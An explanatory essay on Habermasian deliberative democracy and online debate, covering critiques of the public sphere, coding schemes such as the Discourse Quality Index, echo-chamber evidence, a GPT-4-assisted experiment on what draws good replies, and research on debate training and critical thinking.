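# Online deliberative democracy and the effect of generative AI on reasoned public debate

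## What deliberative theory asks of public debate

Deliberative democracy is the view that political decisions get their legitimacy from free and reasoned public discussion, not from voting alone. Deliberation here means discussion in which people give reasons, listen to each other's reasons and may change their minds before a decision. A vote counts people's existing preferences, but deliberative democrats also care how people formed them and whether they ever had to defend them to someone who disagreed.

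The theory comes mainly from the German philosopher and sociologist Jürgen Habermas, who worked on it for about sixty years. Before he died on 14 March 2026, he published a sceptical judgement on social media and rejected the name "Habermas Machine" for an AI system that drafts common statements for groups.

Researchers have asked since the 1990s whether online forums can host deliberation, and since about 2023 whether large language models improve or degrade it. A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict which word or word fragment is likely to come next. It writes by adding one such word or fragment at a time. Further training, often on people's ratings of its answers, turns the model into a chatbot that follows instructions and holds a conversation. Judging whether these models help or harm public debate requires a standard of good debate, and much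 of the research takes its standard from Habermas.

### The public sphere and its decline

Habermas began with history in *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1989; first published in German in 1962), which traces the rise and decline of public debate in Britain, France and Germany. His most compact definition of the public sphere is in a 1964 encyclopedia article, which appeared in English as *The Public Sphere* (1974). It defines the public sphere as the part of social life in which private people confer about matters of general interest and so form a public opinion. All citizens have access to it and are free to assemble, associate and publish. They do not deal with one another there as business partners or as subordinates in a bureaucracy. The state is outside the public sphere, and the public criticises it and tries to control it. Habermas also distinguished public opinion,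 which exists only where people reason together, from mere opinions such as prejudices and habits, which persist by themselves.

In medieval publicity, kings and nobles displayed their rank before an audience that did not argue back. From the late seventeenth century, merchants, writers and some aristocrats began to meet in the coffee houses of London and, later, the salons of Paris. By the first decade of the eighteenth century, London had 3,000 coffee houses, each with its regulars. They talked first about plays and books, then about trade and politics. Periodicals linked the coffee houses, as customers debated the articles and wrote back. At Button's Coffee House, they posted their letters through the jaws of a lion's head. The editor printed a selection every week, which customers could then discuss in turn.

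Habermas, in *Social Structures of the Public Sphere*, the book's second chapter, identified three features these gatherings shared. They disregarded rank, so that only the better argument had authority. They discussed questions that only church and state had previously been allowed to interpret. And they were open in principle to anyone with the money and schooling to read the book or see the play under discussion. Habermas acknowledged that practice fell well short of this, since coffee houses admitted only men and more than half the population lived on the edge of subsistence. But he wrote of the idea of a public of equals, "If not realized, it was at least consequential," because once people had stated it openly, others could hold them to it.

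Habermas traces the decline to a change in what the market sold. In the eighteenth century people paid for books, concerts and theatre seats, but the conversation about them was free. By the middle of the twentieth century broadcasters and publishers were also selling the conversation, packaged for an audience as panel discussions and round-table shows with prearranged positions. The early penny press had already raised its sales by dropping political news and editorials. Later newspapers put accidents, sport and human interest ahead of public affairs, economics and education. Radio and television deepened the decline because listeners could not answer. Habermas called the world of the mass media "a public sphere in appearance only".

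A market can widen access in two ways. It can make good books cheaper, as paperbacks did, so that more people join the debate. It can also make the content less demanding, as Habermas thought the book clubs did, which enlarges the audience but leaves less debate. In the same period, as states took on welfare and economic policy, organised interests bargained with officials without involving the public, and public relations then generated public approval for the results. Habermas called this "refeudalization" because citizens were once more acclaiming decisions that others had already made.

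Habermas wrote in his preface that the book offers a stylised picture, and he confined it to the liberal, educated public. The sociologist Craig Calhoun later objected that Habermas judged the eighteenth century by its best philosophers and the twentieth by its television viewers, which makes the decline look steeper than it was. Online forums restore the ability to reply that broadcasting had taken away. But commercial platforms also make money from the conversation itself, and Habermas located the decline at the point where that began.

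### Communicative action and the three validity claims

The history did not settle what makes an argument "better", or how convincing a person differs from manoeuvring them. Habermas took up these questions in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), starting from everyday speech. He distinguished communicative action, which is speech aimed at reaching understanding through reasons the other person is free to reject, from strategic action, which is speech aimed at getting a result from the other person whether or not reasons convince them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that a speaker implicitly guarantees that good reasons are available if the hearer asks for them, and the hearer may accept or reject what is said. If the hearer accepts, that agreement shapes what the two of them do next.

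In Habermas's account, a speaker vouches for three things, which he called validity claims: that a statement is true, that it is right by shared norms, and that the speaker is sincere. Suppose a resident writes on a town's online forum: "Close Mill Street to cars. Half the pupils at the school walk along it, and I say that as someone who drives there every day." One reader disputes the truth of the post, replying that the council counted the pupils last spring and found that one in five walk along the street. Another accepts the figure but disputes the post's rightness, objecting that the town has no right to put the burden on disabled residents who cannot walk from the car park. A third questions the writer's sincerity, pointing out that the writer has a house for sale on Mill Street and asking whether the pupils are the real reason.

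The resident can answer a challenge to the facts with another count. If the challenge is about fairness, the resident can argue the point and perhaps amend the proposal to let permit holders through. Doubts about sincerity are harder to answer, because the resident can settle them only through conduct over time, not by giving more assurances of honesty.

Now suppose that a property developer wrote the same post, word for word, and ran five accounts to applaud it. The developer wants the street closed whether or not anyone finds the reasons good, and the scheme works only while readers take the posts for ordinary contributions. Habermas inferred that strategic speech is parasitic on communicative speech, which does not depend on strategic speech in turn.

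According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most commentators think Habermas failed to prove this, partly because he built the conclusion into his definitions. Uwe Steinhoff holds that communicative rationality reduces to instrumental rationality, while Joseph Heath has offered a separate argument on Habermas's side. The list of three claims is also open to doubt, since a hearer may reject an utterance for its volume or style. People can also act strategically on behalf of a hospital or a union, though Habermas tended to assume that strategic speakers are selfish.

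The proof matters little for the study of actual debates. Researchers can still use the distinction and the three kinds of challenge to sort the replies in a thread. A more practical problem is that they can't read motives from text. A transcript shows whether someone gave a reason, but not whether that person would have yielded to a better one.

### The ideal speech situation

Habermas held that people who begin to argue over a disputed claim already take certain conditions for granted, which he called the ideal speech situation. The rules of argument he set out in 1983, borrowing from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, allow everyone able to speak to take part, to question or introduce any assertion, and to express their attitudes, wishes and needs. Nobody may use coercion, from inside or outside the discussion, to keep others from exercising these rights. He had put the idea more briefly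 in *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), writing that no force operates except that of the better argument.

No real meeting satisfies these conditions. Time runs out, some participants know more than others, and some have to speak in front of their employers. Habermas's claim is about what people commit themselves to when they argue in earnest, not about how meetings actually run. A committee that claimed to have convinced everyone by silencing half of them would contradict itself, because silencing people does not convince them. The ideal is therefore a standard that arguers already apply to one another. An observer can apply it to any forum too, by asking who was absent, who could not reply, which questions the moderators barred, and how far money or threats affected the result. The ideal does not specify how to weigh one shortfall against another. Anonymity, for instance, may free timid people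 to speak but also make sincerity almost impossible to check.

The theory also does not require every discussion to end in consensus. People who argue for a claim aim at agreement, in that they offer reasons they think ought to convince anyone, but they may not reach it. Habermas treated a majority vote as a break in a continuing argument, in which the losers go along with the decision for now and keep the right to reopen it. Where the parties' interests conflict and they have none in common, he accepted a fair compromise. The losing side must have had its say and must be able to try again.

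### The two-track model

A modern state cannot have all its citizens discuss every decision, and Habermas did not ask for that. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) he divided the work between two tracks. On the informal track, people talk in associations, in the press, at work and now online, without an agenda or rules of procedure. Because they don't have to decide anything, they can discuss freely and pick up problems early from the people who feel them. On the formal track, parliaments, courts and other official bodies work under rules, examine the proposals that reach them and make binding decisions. Habermas described the political public sphere as a "sounding board" for problems that affect the whole society and a "filter-bed" that retains contributions that express widely shared interests (cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

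Law connects public discussion to government action. Bohman (1994), in *Complexity, Pluralism, and the Constitutional State*, quotes Habermas's description of law as "the medium for transforming communicative power into administrative power". Communicative power is the backing a conclusion gains when citizens reach it in free discussion, and administrative power is officials' capacity to carry out a decision. For example, environmental campaigners might raise a danger that ministries have overlooked, after which journalists take it up, parties adopt it, parliament passes a statute and an agency enforces it. Habermas conceded that officials and large interests set most of the agenda in ordinary times, and that citizens' groups prevail mainly when a sense of crisis mobilises a wider public.

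The philosopher Jeffrey Flynn has pointed out that Habermas used the term "communicative power" inconsistently. A lively forum already holds some of this power if arguments in informal publics are enough to generate it, but has at most influence if the power belongs to institutions that make binding decisions. Habermas's model also depends on conditions that no forum can supply for itself. Habermas (2006) included among these a separation of the state from the market, rights of communication and association, and regulation that secures a diversity of independent mass media.

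On this view, a single forum doesn't have to achieve as much. A thread that ends in disagreement can still be useful if it raises a problem or a reason that people take up elsewhere. Researchers who study only the thread can judge the quality of the discussion, but not whether it contributed to a decision.

### Exclusion, style and conflict

The American philosopher Nancy Fraser thought democratic theory needed something like the public sphere, but she objected to Habermas's version of it. In *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, Fraser (1990) drew on historians who had re-examined the period he studied. Joan Landes had found that French republicans defined their "rational" and "manly" public speech against a salon culture in which women played a leading part. Geoff Eley had described the clubs and associations of the time as a training ground for bourgeois men preparing to govern. Mary Ryan had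 documented how nineteenth-century North American women, shut out of official politics, reached public life through their own associations, street protests and parades. Fraser concluded that the bourgeois public formed itself partly through exclusion, and that rival publics existed from the start.

The coffee-house rule was to speak as if everyone were equal. Fraser's central argument is that this pretence usually favours those on top, because the manners of the discussion are already theirs. She cited research showing that even in meetings that exclude nobody, men interrupt women more than women interrupt men, men take more and longer turns, and the group more often ignores what women say. She thought it better to discuss such inequalities openly, and held that participation on equal terms ultimately requires removing systemic social inequality. She also opposed barring "private" matters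 from debate. Domestic violence was considered private until feminists argued, against the majority view, that it concerned everyone.

Fraser concluded from this that in unequal societies several competing publics serve democracy better than one. Members of subordinated groups need places, which she called subaltern counterpublics, to work out what they want to say before they address the wider public. Her example was the American feminist movement, whose journals, bookstores and conferences produced terms such as "sexism" and "date rape" that later entered general debate. She also noted that some counterpublics are anti-democratic.

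Habermas conceded much of this. He admitted that he had neglected plebeian publics, and his later work describes many public spheres that overlap and are open to one another. *The Long Life of Nancy Fraser's "Rethinking the Public Sphere"* treats the attention to inequality and the plurality of publics as now established in deliberative theory. The concession matters for the internet, where different groups usually have separate forums. Fraser does not consider separation alone a defect. But a counterpublic gives its members room to regroup and also addresses a wider audience, and a group that talks only to itself does only the first.

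According to Scudder (2015), the American political theorists Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders both argued that a model of deliberation that admits only rational argument is presented as neutral but favours those in power, including white men, over people who speak with emotion or rhetoric. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young proposed counting greeting, rhetoric and storytelling as political communication alongside argument. In "Against Deliberation" (1997), Sanders recommended testimony, in which people state their own perspective without first having to frame it as a contribution to a common problem.

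Many deliberative theorists have accepted the wider list, with conditions. John Dryzek would admit any form of communication that does not coerce and can connect a particular experience to a more general point. A resident's story about a car nearly hitting her son on Mill Street would easily meet both conditions. Peter Levine, a scholar of civic studies, writes, "It is the autocrat who says, 'Because I said so.'" He argues that demanding reasons has long been a weapon of the weak, since privileged people often feel no need to give any.

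These replies leave part of Sanders's argument unanswered. She argued that a group may ignore some people however well they put their reasons, and that "one cannot counter a pernicious group dynamic with a good reason". Allowing more styles of speech does not make a group listen to the people it ignores. Unlike much in this dispute, her claim can be tested, by counting who gets answers and checking whether similar posts get different responses under different names.

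The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe went further than Fraser, Young or Sanders and rejected the deliberative ideal itself. In "Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?" (1999) and *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argued that politics always sets an "us" against a "them" and that some conflicts over values have no rational solution. She saw any consensus as the temporary result of someone's dominance, and thought it always excludes somebody. She therefore held that theorists are wrong to treat passion and partisanship as obstacles to agreement, because both are essential to politics, and that people with no legitimate outlet for their conflicts may turn to extremist movements. Mouffe wanted institutions that turn enemies into adversaries, who fight over what liberty and equality mean but accept each other's right to do so.

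Two replies narrow the gap between Mouffe and deliberative theorists. First, Mouffe's adversaries already share a commitment to liberty and equality and accept each other's standing, which is much of what Habermas asks of people who argue. Second, deliberation can improve a conflict without ending it. Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer describe a "meta-consensus", in which opponents agree on which considerations and options deserve a hearing but still choose differently. Where the parties reject even that much, Mouffe's objection holds, and they have little common ground from which to argue. Her warning also applies to evidence of agreement, because a group that moves towards agreement may have learned something or its dissenters may have given up, and measuring agreement alone does not show which happened.

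### Mini-publics and Fishkin's trilemma

Since the 1970s reformers have tried to create better conditions for discussion on a small scale. A mini-public is a small group of citizens, usually drawn by lot, who study and discuss a public question. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018, with 99 citizens and a chair, recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, which voters then repealed in a referendum. The American political scientist James Fishkin devised another form, the Deliberative Poll. Organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issue in moderated small groups and question experts, then survey them again. The change between the surveys suggests what the wider public might think given the same chance to consider the question.

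The philosopher Cristina Lafont has objected that citizens who did not take part in a mini-public have no good reason to defer to its conclusions, since they have not gone through the arguments themselves. In her view, a mini-public should inform the wider debate rather than replace it, which would place it on Habermas's informal track.

In *When the People Speak* (2009), Fishkin described the general problem as a conflict among three democratic goals, which are political equality (everyone's views count the same), mass participation and deliberation. Under ordinary conditions, he argued, institutions that secure any two of these undermine the third. A referendum gives every voter an equal vote and draws in millions, but most have little reason to study the question because a single vote hardly ever decides the result. A mini-public chosen by lot combines equality with deliberation but excludes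 nearly everyone. Open meetings combine participation with deliberation, but educated and already committed people attend in larger numbers than others.

An open online forum resembles the open meeting because whoever shows up takes part. Fishkin thought that a society could in principle have all three, and with the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman he proposed a national holiday on which the government would pay citizens to deliberate before an election. The obstacle is largely cost. A million people in groups of ten would form 100,000 groups, each needing a moderator and someone to report its discussion. Language models have drawn interest partly because one system can do this work for many groups at once, but cheaper moderation does not by itself change who takes part.

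## What studies of online forums found

From the late 1990s, researchers studied how far online political discussions met Habermas's conditions. They usually used content analysis, in which coders record whether each message has certain features, such as a reason, an insult or a reply to someone else, and the researcher counts the results. The counts are meaningful only if the features represent Habermas's conditions, so much of the early work went into choosing the features.

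### Turning conditions into counts

In *Extending the Public Sphere through Cyberspace* (2001), the sociologist Lincoln Dahlberg set out six requirements for discussion. It should be independent of the state and of business. Participants should give reasons and criticise each other's, examine their own assumptions, try to understand the other side's position, and be honest about their interests and intentions. Everyone affected should have an equal chance to speak. In *The Habermasian Public Sphere*, he argued that such criteria have to draw on the theory of communicative action as well as the earlier history of the public sphere, because the theory locates reason in the exchange between people.

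Dahlberg applied the list to Minnesota E-Democracy, a volunteer project that had run an email discussion of state politics since 1994. Members had to sign their posts with their real name and city and could send only two messages a day. The manager did not approve messages in advance, but could suspend a member for six months. Scott Aikens, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the email discussion's early months, reported that more people wrote in each thread after the two-message limit took effect. A third of those who answered his survey said the discussions had affected their thinking in some way.

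The list did worst on equality. In the year to October 1999, 28 of the 276 people who posted wrote more than three-quarters of the messages, and roughly 170 other subscribers wrote nothing. In the summer of 1998, about 80 per cent of the posters whose signatures indicated a gender were men. One member, Renee Jensen, complained that the men "stepped over" women's comments unless a woman wrote something "feisty". Two men replied that women should learn to stand the heat. Fraser had described much the same thing in face-to-face meetings, and limiting everyone to two messages a day did not prevent it.

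These figures for equality are solid because Dahlberg could count messages and signatures. The evidence on respect and self-examination is weaker because it comes from personal observation, interviews and a survey whose respondents chose to take part. The claim that the list did better than Usenet also lacks a comparable count of Usenet posts to support it.

Usenet was a worldwide system of discussion boards, called newsgroups, most of which had no moderator. Kelly, Fisher and Smith (2005), in *Debate, Division, and Diversity*, called such places "the wilds of threaded discussion", as opposed to forums designed for deliberation. Wilhelm (1998), in *Virtual sounding boards*, analysed a random sample of posts from self-described political newsgroups and found short-lived, overlapping conversations, usually among people who already agreed. The title alludes to Habermas's "sounding board", which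 such brief conversations can hardly provide.

Papacharissi (2004), in *Democracy online*, reached a more favourable conclusion by distinguishing impoliteness from incivility. Impoliteness included name-calling, vulgarity and sarcasm, while incivility meant threatening democracy, threatening other people's rights or stereotyping social groups. She randomly selected 10 of 147 political newsgroups and coded 268 messages from 20 of their threads, several of which were about the war in Kosovo. Of these messages, 22 per cent were impolite, 14 per cent were uncivil, and 30 per cent were at least one of the two. Two-thirds of the incivility targeted people outside the discussion, such as politicians and ethnic groups.

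Papacharissi's test for civility allows an angry post that attacks a policy but rules out a proposal to take away a minority's rights, however courteous. This answers part of Young's complaint about deliberative theory, because the test does not equate calm manners with good argument. But the test is easy to pass, since a message does not have to give any reasons.

Counting how often people answer each other is harder than it looks. Fuchs (2006), in *eParticipation Research*, classed 79.6 per cent of messages on an Austrian political forum as interactive responses. Papacharissi's figure was 86 per cent, but she left out threads with only a couple of messages. Janssen and Kies (2005), in *Online Forums and Deliberative Democracy*, reviewed the early research and treated Usenet groups, political web forums and official consultations separately, because the same count can mean different things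 in each.

Raphaël Kies later expanded their scheme into nine criteria, which he describes in *Online Deliberative Matrix* (2022). Four concern what a transcript shows (inclusion, equality, replies and reasons), three concern attitudes (self-examination, empathy and sincerity), and the last two are the range of opinions present and the forum's effect on the outside world. Researchers have used some or all of them to study an Italian party's forum, Barcelona's city platform and American candidates' Facebook pages. Kies warns that a message can appear in a thread without responding to anything above it. Few replies are a sign of failed deliberation only if the reason is that nobody is listening, and they may also mean that nobody cares or that everyone agrees.

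Kies also wants a stricter standard for some sites than for others. A government consultation should affect a decision, but an independent forum need not, and a neutral newspaper should host a wider range of opinion than a partisan one. This follows from Habermas's two tracks, but it makes scores from different sites hard to compare.

### Scoring a post with the Discourse Quality Index

The most detailed coding scheme came from the study of parliaments. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which scores each contribution to a debate in seven categories. Coders look only at the parts of a speech that make a demand, a proposal about what somebody should or should not decide.

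Suppose some residents in the thread about Mill Street want to close the street to cars all day, but the shopkeepers want to keep it open because their deliveries come by road. A new post reads, "Let's close Mill Street only from eight to nine on school days, so that no car can hit a child walking to school there. Most of the children who walk come from families too poor to own a car. The shopkeepers have a good point about deliveries, and they'd still have the rest of the day."

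| Category | Codes | The Mill Street post |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0 if someone cuts the speaker off, 1 if not | 1: nobody stopped the writer from posting |
| Level of justification | 0 no reason; 1 a reason without a clear link to the demand; 2 one complete link; 3 two or more | 2: no cars, so no collisions |
| Content of justification | 0 names a group's interests; 1 neutral; 2a the greatest good of the greatest number; 2b help for the worst off. A speech can get several codes | 0 and 2b: it names shopkeepers and children, and appeals to the needs of poor families |
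| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0 only negative remarks; 1 neither negative nor positive; 2 at least one positive remark | 1: it neither praises nor criticises the children or their families |
| Respect for other people's demands | The same three codes | 1: it does not judge the demand to keep the street open |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 ignores them; 1 mentions and belittles them; 2 mentions them neutrally; 3 values them | 3: "a good point about deliveries" |
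| Constructive politics | 0 holds to a position; 1 offers a compromise that belongs to some other debate; 2 offers one that fits this debate | 2: one hour instead of all day |

Another coder might count the remark about deliveries as a second complete reason, which would raise the level of justification to 3. Such disagreements are common. Steenbergen and colleagues tried the index on a five-hour debate about women's issues in the British House of Commons in February 1998. Two coders separately coded 56 speeches and agreed on 91.5 per cent of all judgments, but on only 73 per cent of those about the level of justification.

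Steenbergen and colleagues calculate the total by adding only those of the seven codes that vary and that rise and fall together. In the Commons debate these included the level of justification, respect for groups, and whether the speaker appealed to the common good. They left out constructive politics because no speaker offered a compromise, and respect for other people's demands because it tended to fall as the other scores rose. On that three-part sum the Mill Street post gets 4 out of 6, with no points for its compromise, compared with an average of 3.98 for the debate.

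Bächtiger and Lindell point out that researchers have never settled on DQI threshold values that separate high from low quality, so the index is better suited to comparing debates than to judging whether a single debate counts as deliberation.

The index's omissions matter more online than in parliament. It counts jokes, questions and personal stories only if they come with a demand. Its participation code records interruptions, which rarely happen when people post in writing, and doesn't account for people who never got to post. Steenbergen and colleagues also left out sincerity, which coders cannot observe, so the Mill Street post would get the same score if the property developer with five accounts had written it.

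### How the design of a platform matters

Design may partly explain why forums differ so much. *A Systematic Review of Online Deliberation Research* (Dennis Friess and Christiane Eilders, 2015) linked the quality of discussion to several design choices: whether people post in their own time or at the same time, how moderators work, whether the forum has any influence on a decision, how specific the question is, and how good the background information is.

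Asynchronous discussion, in which people post in their own time, lets them look things up and think before they answer, whereas live chat favors people who type fast. A narrow question also helps because participants can tell when a post is off topic. For example, "Should Mill Street close at school time?" gives people a specific proposal to argue over instead of inviting a list of grievances, as "What do you think about traffic?" does.

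In *Design Matters!* (2017), Friess, Eilders and Katharina Esau compared users' comments on different news platforms. Comments on news forums came closest to deliberation, followed by those on news websites and then those on Facebook. The researchers attributed this ranking to moderation, the availability of information and the focus on a well-defined topic. The comparison cannot fully separate the effects of these features from one another, or from differences between the people who use each site. Someone who seeks out a debating forum may argue more carefully than someone who comments on Facebook.

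Kies contrasts moderators who act as censors, deleting opinions at odds with the site's politics, with those who summarise the debate, supply background and give minority views more prominence. Several studies he cites suggest that balanced moderation is crucial for an open and deliberative discussion. Heavy moderation can make a forum more polite, but other studies found that it can also make participants think the procedure less fair and the resulting policy less legitimate.

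Anonymity is the most disputed feature. It tends to increase the number of posts and lower their quality, according to work that Kies cites. The journalism researcher Arthur Santana (2014) compared readers' comments on immigration at American newspapers and found that about 53 per cent were uncivil where commenters were anonymous, against 29 per cent where they used their names. But the newspapers also had different readers. Alfred Moore and colleagues (2021) made a better comparison by following a single site, the *Huffington Post*, through two changes of its rules. In some 45 million comments, the wording was most complex, with more signs of weighing and qualifying, after the site tied each pseudonym to a verified account. It became less complex when commenting moved to Facebook, where most people use their real names. So a lasting reputation may matter more than a legal name. A pseudonym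 also protects people whose employer or family might object to what they write.

Commercial platforms mostly made the opposite choices to those on Friess and Eilders's list. In *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), Enríquez, Pei and Pentland argue that unlimited commenting lets a few voices crowd out the rest and that reply buttons make quarrels easier. They add that a business funded by advertising has reason to promote whatever keeps people scrolling. Newer platforms built for deliberation, including the consultation tool Polis, have gone back to measures such as limiting how often people may comment, much as the Minnesota list did in the 1990s.

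The medium may matter less than these choices. In 2004 Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Shanto Iyengar reported broadly similar results from an online and a face-to-face Deliberative Poll on American foreign policy. But the participants were a random sample in moderated groups, and hardly anyone encounters political discussion online that way.

### Echo chambers

A well-run thread may still contain only one side of a debate. In *Republic.com* (2001), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that the internet would let people filter out views they disliked and gather with people who agreed with them, in what he called echo chambers. He based his argument on group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to take a more extreme position after they talk. Most of the new arguments they hear support what they already believe, and they want the group's approval.

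Experiments support this mechanism. In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie gathered people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions with others from their own city. Most groups became more extreme and less varied in their views. In a larger British experiment, Sara Hobolt, Katharina Lawall and James Tilley (2024) randomly assigned party supporters to like-minded or mixed groups. Supporters of opposing parties ended up further apart on policy and more hostile to the other party after discussion in like-minded groups than in mixed ones.

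Studies have given little support to the stronger thesis that most people online live in such groups and that this explains why politics has become so polarized. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2011) found that American conservatives and liberals were more separated when they read news online than when they watched it on television, but much less separated than when they discussed politics in person. In a British survey, Elizabeth Dubois and Grant Blank (2018) estimated that only about 8 per cent of internet users were at risk of being in an echo chamber, because most people followed several media and ran into disagreement in one of them. Magdalena Wojcieszak and Diana Mutz (2009) found that Americans met opposing views more often in online groups about hobbies and other leisure interests than in political ones. This fits Wilhelm's result, because he had sampled the groups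 where agreement was most likely.

Showing people less content from their own side, or more from the other, does not reliably make them more moderate. In a study of more than 23,000 Facebook users during the 2020 American election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) worked with the company to cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of them. Those users' political attitudes did not measurably change over three months. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) paid Twitter users to follow an account that relayed messages from the other party's leading figures. After a month, the Republicans had become more conservative, while the Democrats' views had not changed significantly.

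The two sets of results are compatible. Discussion among people who agree can push them to extremes, but few people hear only their own side. Reading opponents' posts, as Bail's participants did with politicians' slogans, is also different from talking with opponents, as members of the mixed groups in Britain did.

### Habermas on the new structural transformation

Habermas returned to the subject in *A New Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere and Deliberative Politics* (2022; English edition 2023), where he compared the internet with the printing press. Printing made everyone a potential reader, but it took centuries before most people could read. Digital platforms have made everyone a potential author, and he thought people would again need time to learn the role.

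Habermas's main complaint was that platforms lack editors. A newspaper selects, checks and takes responsibility for what it prints, while a platform carries what its users write and disclaims responsibility for it. Habermas welcomed the freedom this gives to people whom editors had ignored. But he feared that without editors the public would split into circles, neither private nor properly public, whose members confirm one another's views and shut out dissent. Citizens would then lose the sense that they all face the same questions. He concluded that a media system that keeps the public sphere open to all is a constitutional requirement rather than a political preference.

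This was a change of emphasis for someone who had once blamed newspapers and broadcasters for the decline of public debate. It also relies on the idea of closed circles, which the evidence on echo chambers only partly supports. In a 2023 article, the political theorist Simone Chambers argued that fragmentation is lopsided and more a political problem than a technological one. The American case fits her view. Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts mapped links and shares among American news outlets in *Network Propaganda* (2018) and found that right-wing outlets formed a closed cluster while the rest stayed connected to mainstream journalism. If technology alone broke up the public, both sides should have split off to a similar degree.

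Another criticism draws on Habermas's own earlier work. Fuchs (2026), in *Reason and Communication*, applies the idea of "refeudalization" to an internet shaped by targeted advertising, bots, AI-generated posts and algorithms that rank people by reputation. On this view, who owns the platforms and what they sell are bigger problems than the lack of editors, and bringing back editors would not change either.

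Habermas's argument about editors holds even if echo chambers are rarer than he thought, because someone can encounter many opposing views and still have no way to tell which of them anyone has checked.

### What transcripts leave out

Content analysis covers only what people wrote, but Kies notes that silent readers, known as lurkers, are by far the most numerous users. The quality of the posts doesn't show how many people read them or learned from them. Content analysis also misses people who gave up. The women who left the Minnesota list, or thought about starting their own, would not appear in any sample of its later posts, and the discussion might look calmer without them.

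Changes of mind are just as hard to detect. Some researchers count the posts in which a writer admits to having been persuaded. Kies considers this often meaningless, because deliberation requires only that people be ready to change their minds, and someone who has heard a weak argument has no reason to. People may also be persuaded a week later, or be too proud to say so. He recommends surveys and interviews that ask both writers and readers whether they felt better informed and stopped to think about a disagreement. These methods can't establish sincerity either, since a person who deceived the forum may well deceive the interviewer. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers coding posts also cannot be sure that a person wrote them.

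Counting posts also doesn't establish causes. If polite messages get polite replies, the messages may have encouraged politeness, or polite people may have chosen polite threads. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to randomly assign who receives which kind of message.

### An experiment on what draws a good reply

For *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) recruited 1,789 people in the United States and 1,551 in Britain in the summer of 2023, all supporters of one of their country's two main parties. Each participant wrote an imaginary social media post about a political issue that mattered to them and gave their reasons. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 then wrote a counterargument to each post, which appeared to the participant as a reply from a fictitious user.

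The researchers randomly varied four features of the reply: whether it was respectful or mocking, whether it cited evidence or merely expressed anger or sadness at the opinion, whether it offered further discussion or ruled out compromise, and whether its writer claimed to support the participant's party, claimed to support the other party, or mentioned no party. The model wrote the sentences for each feature separately so that a mocking tone, for example, would not alter the evidence. Participants then answered, and three people coded their answers without help from a model. An answer counted as high quality if it contained no disrespect or partisan attack and either linked a reason clearly to a position or showed willingness to compromise.

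Respect raised the chance of a high-quality answer by nine percentage points, evidence by six and openness to compromise by five. Leaving out any party label added four or five points, even compared with a label from the participant's own party. With all four in place, the estimated chance rose from 24 to 47 per cent. Among the roughly 150 people who received the best combination, 47 per cent gave a high-quality answer, compared with 29 per cent of a similar number who received its opposite. The best combination therefore made a high-quality answer about 1.6 to 2 times as likely.

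People largely matched the style of the counterargument they received, answering with evidence when given evidence and with mockery when mocked. This explains part of the result, because the researchers judged the replies by much the same qualities they had varied in the counterarguments. But each quality also affected others. Participants who received evidence were less often disrespectful, and those who received an offer of compromise more often gave a reason of some kind. Evidence improved the replies even when it came with an insult.

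Evidence and respect also made participants more willing to grant that opponents might have valid reasons, but changed neither their position on the issue nor their certainty about it. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that people hold firmly to their views on the issues they care about most, and participants had chosen to write about those issues. Considerate objections persuaded no better than rude ones, but the experiment cannot show whether either kind persuades at all, because every group read a counterargument.

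This result is awkward for deliberative theory, in which the better argument is supposed to have some influence. But it comes from a single exchange, whereas the changes of mind reported from the Minnesota list built up over months. The participants also answered because the survey required it, and on a real forum many of them would have read the counterargument without replying.

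## What debating and relying on AI do to critical thinking

People who deliberate have to find reasons, weigh other people's and notice when their own are weak. Debating leagues have long said that debate trains these skills, and since ChatGPT's release many teachers have worried that chatbots erode them. Researchers who study these two claims call the skills critical thinking, but they measure them in very different ways.

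### How researchers measure critical thinking

The philosopher Robert Ennis defined critical thinking as reasonable and reflective thinking about what to believe or do. Test designers break this into smaller skills. The Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, a multiple-choice test common in studies of debaters, covers drawing inferences, recognising assumptions, deduction, interpreting evidence and judging the strength of arguments. In an inference question, people might read that one pupil in five walks to school along Mill Street, and then judge whether most of the others come by car. The correct answer is that they can't tell, because the others may cycle, take a bus or walk along another street.

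Other researchers score essays, use school reading exams or survey people about how much they thought about a task. A test measures what people can do when told to be careful, an essay shows more of what they do by habit, and a survey records only how they see their own thinking. People who score well on any of these measures are not necessarily fair to opponents. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that people with high intelligence scores favour their own side of an argument about as much as everyone else.

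### Debate training and the selection problem

The best-known evidence for debate is a meta-analysis by Mike Allen and colleagues (1999), which pooled the results of earlier studies on communication skills courses and on competitive speech and debate. The average correlation between training and critical thinking was 0.18 in studies that followed people over time and 0.20 in studies that compared different people at one time. These averages correspond to a Cohen's d of roughly 0.4. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Competitive speech and debate had the largest effect.

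Advocates tend to cite a more impressive number, a 44 per cent improvement in critical-thinking ability, as DebateUS does in *Debate is the one thing a machine can’t do for a student*. Allen and colleagues gave the figure themselves, using a conversion called the binomial effect size display. If half of a group of students have had training and half of the whole group score above the median, a correlation of 0.18 means that 59 per cent of the trained students and 41 per cent of the untrained ones score above the median. Because 59 is 44 per cent more than 41, the trained students are 44 per cent more likely to score above the median, which does not mean that their test scores are 44 per cent higher.

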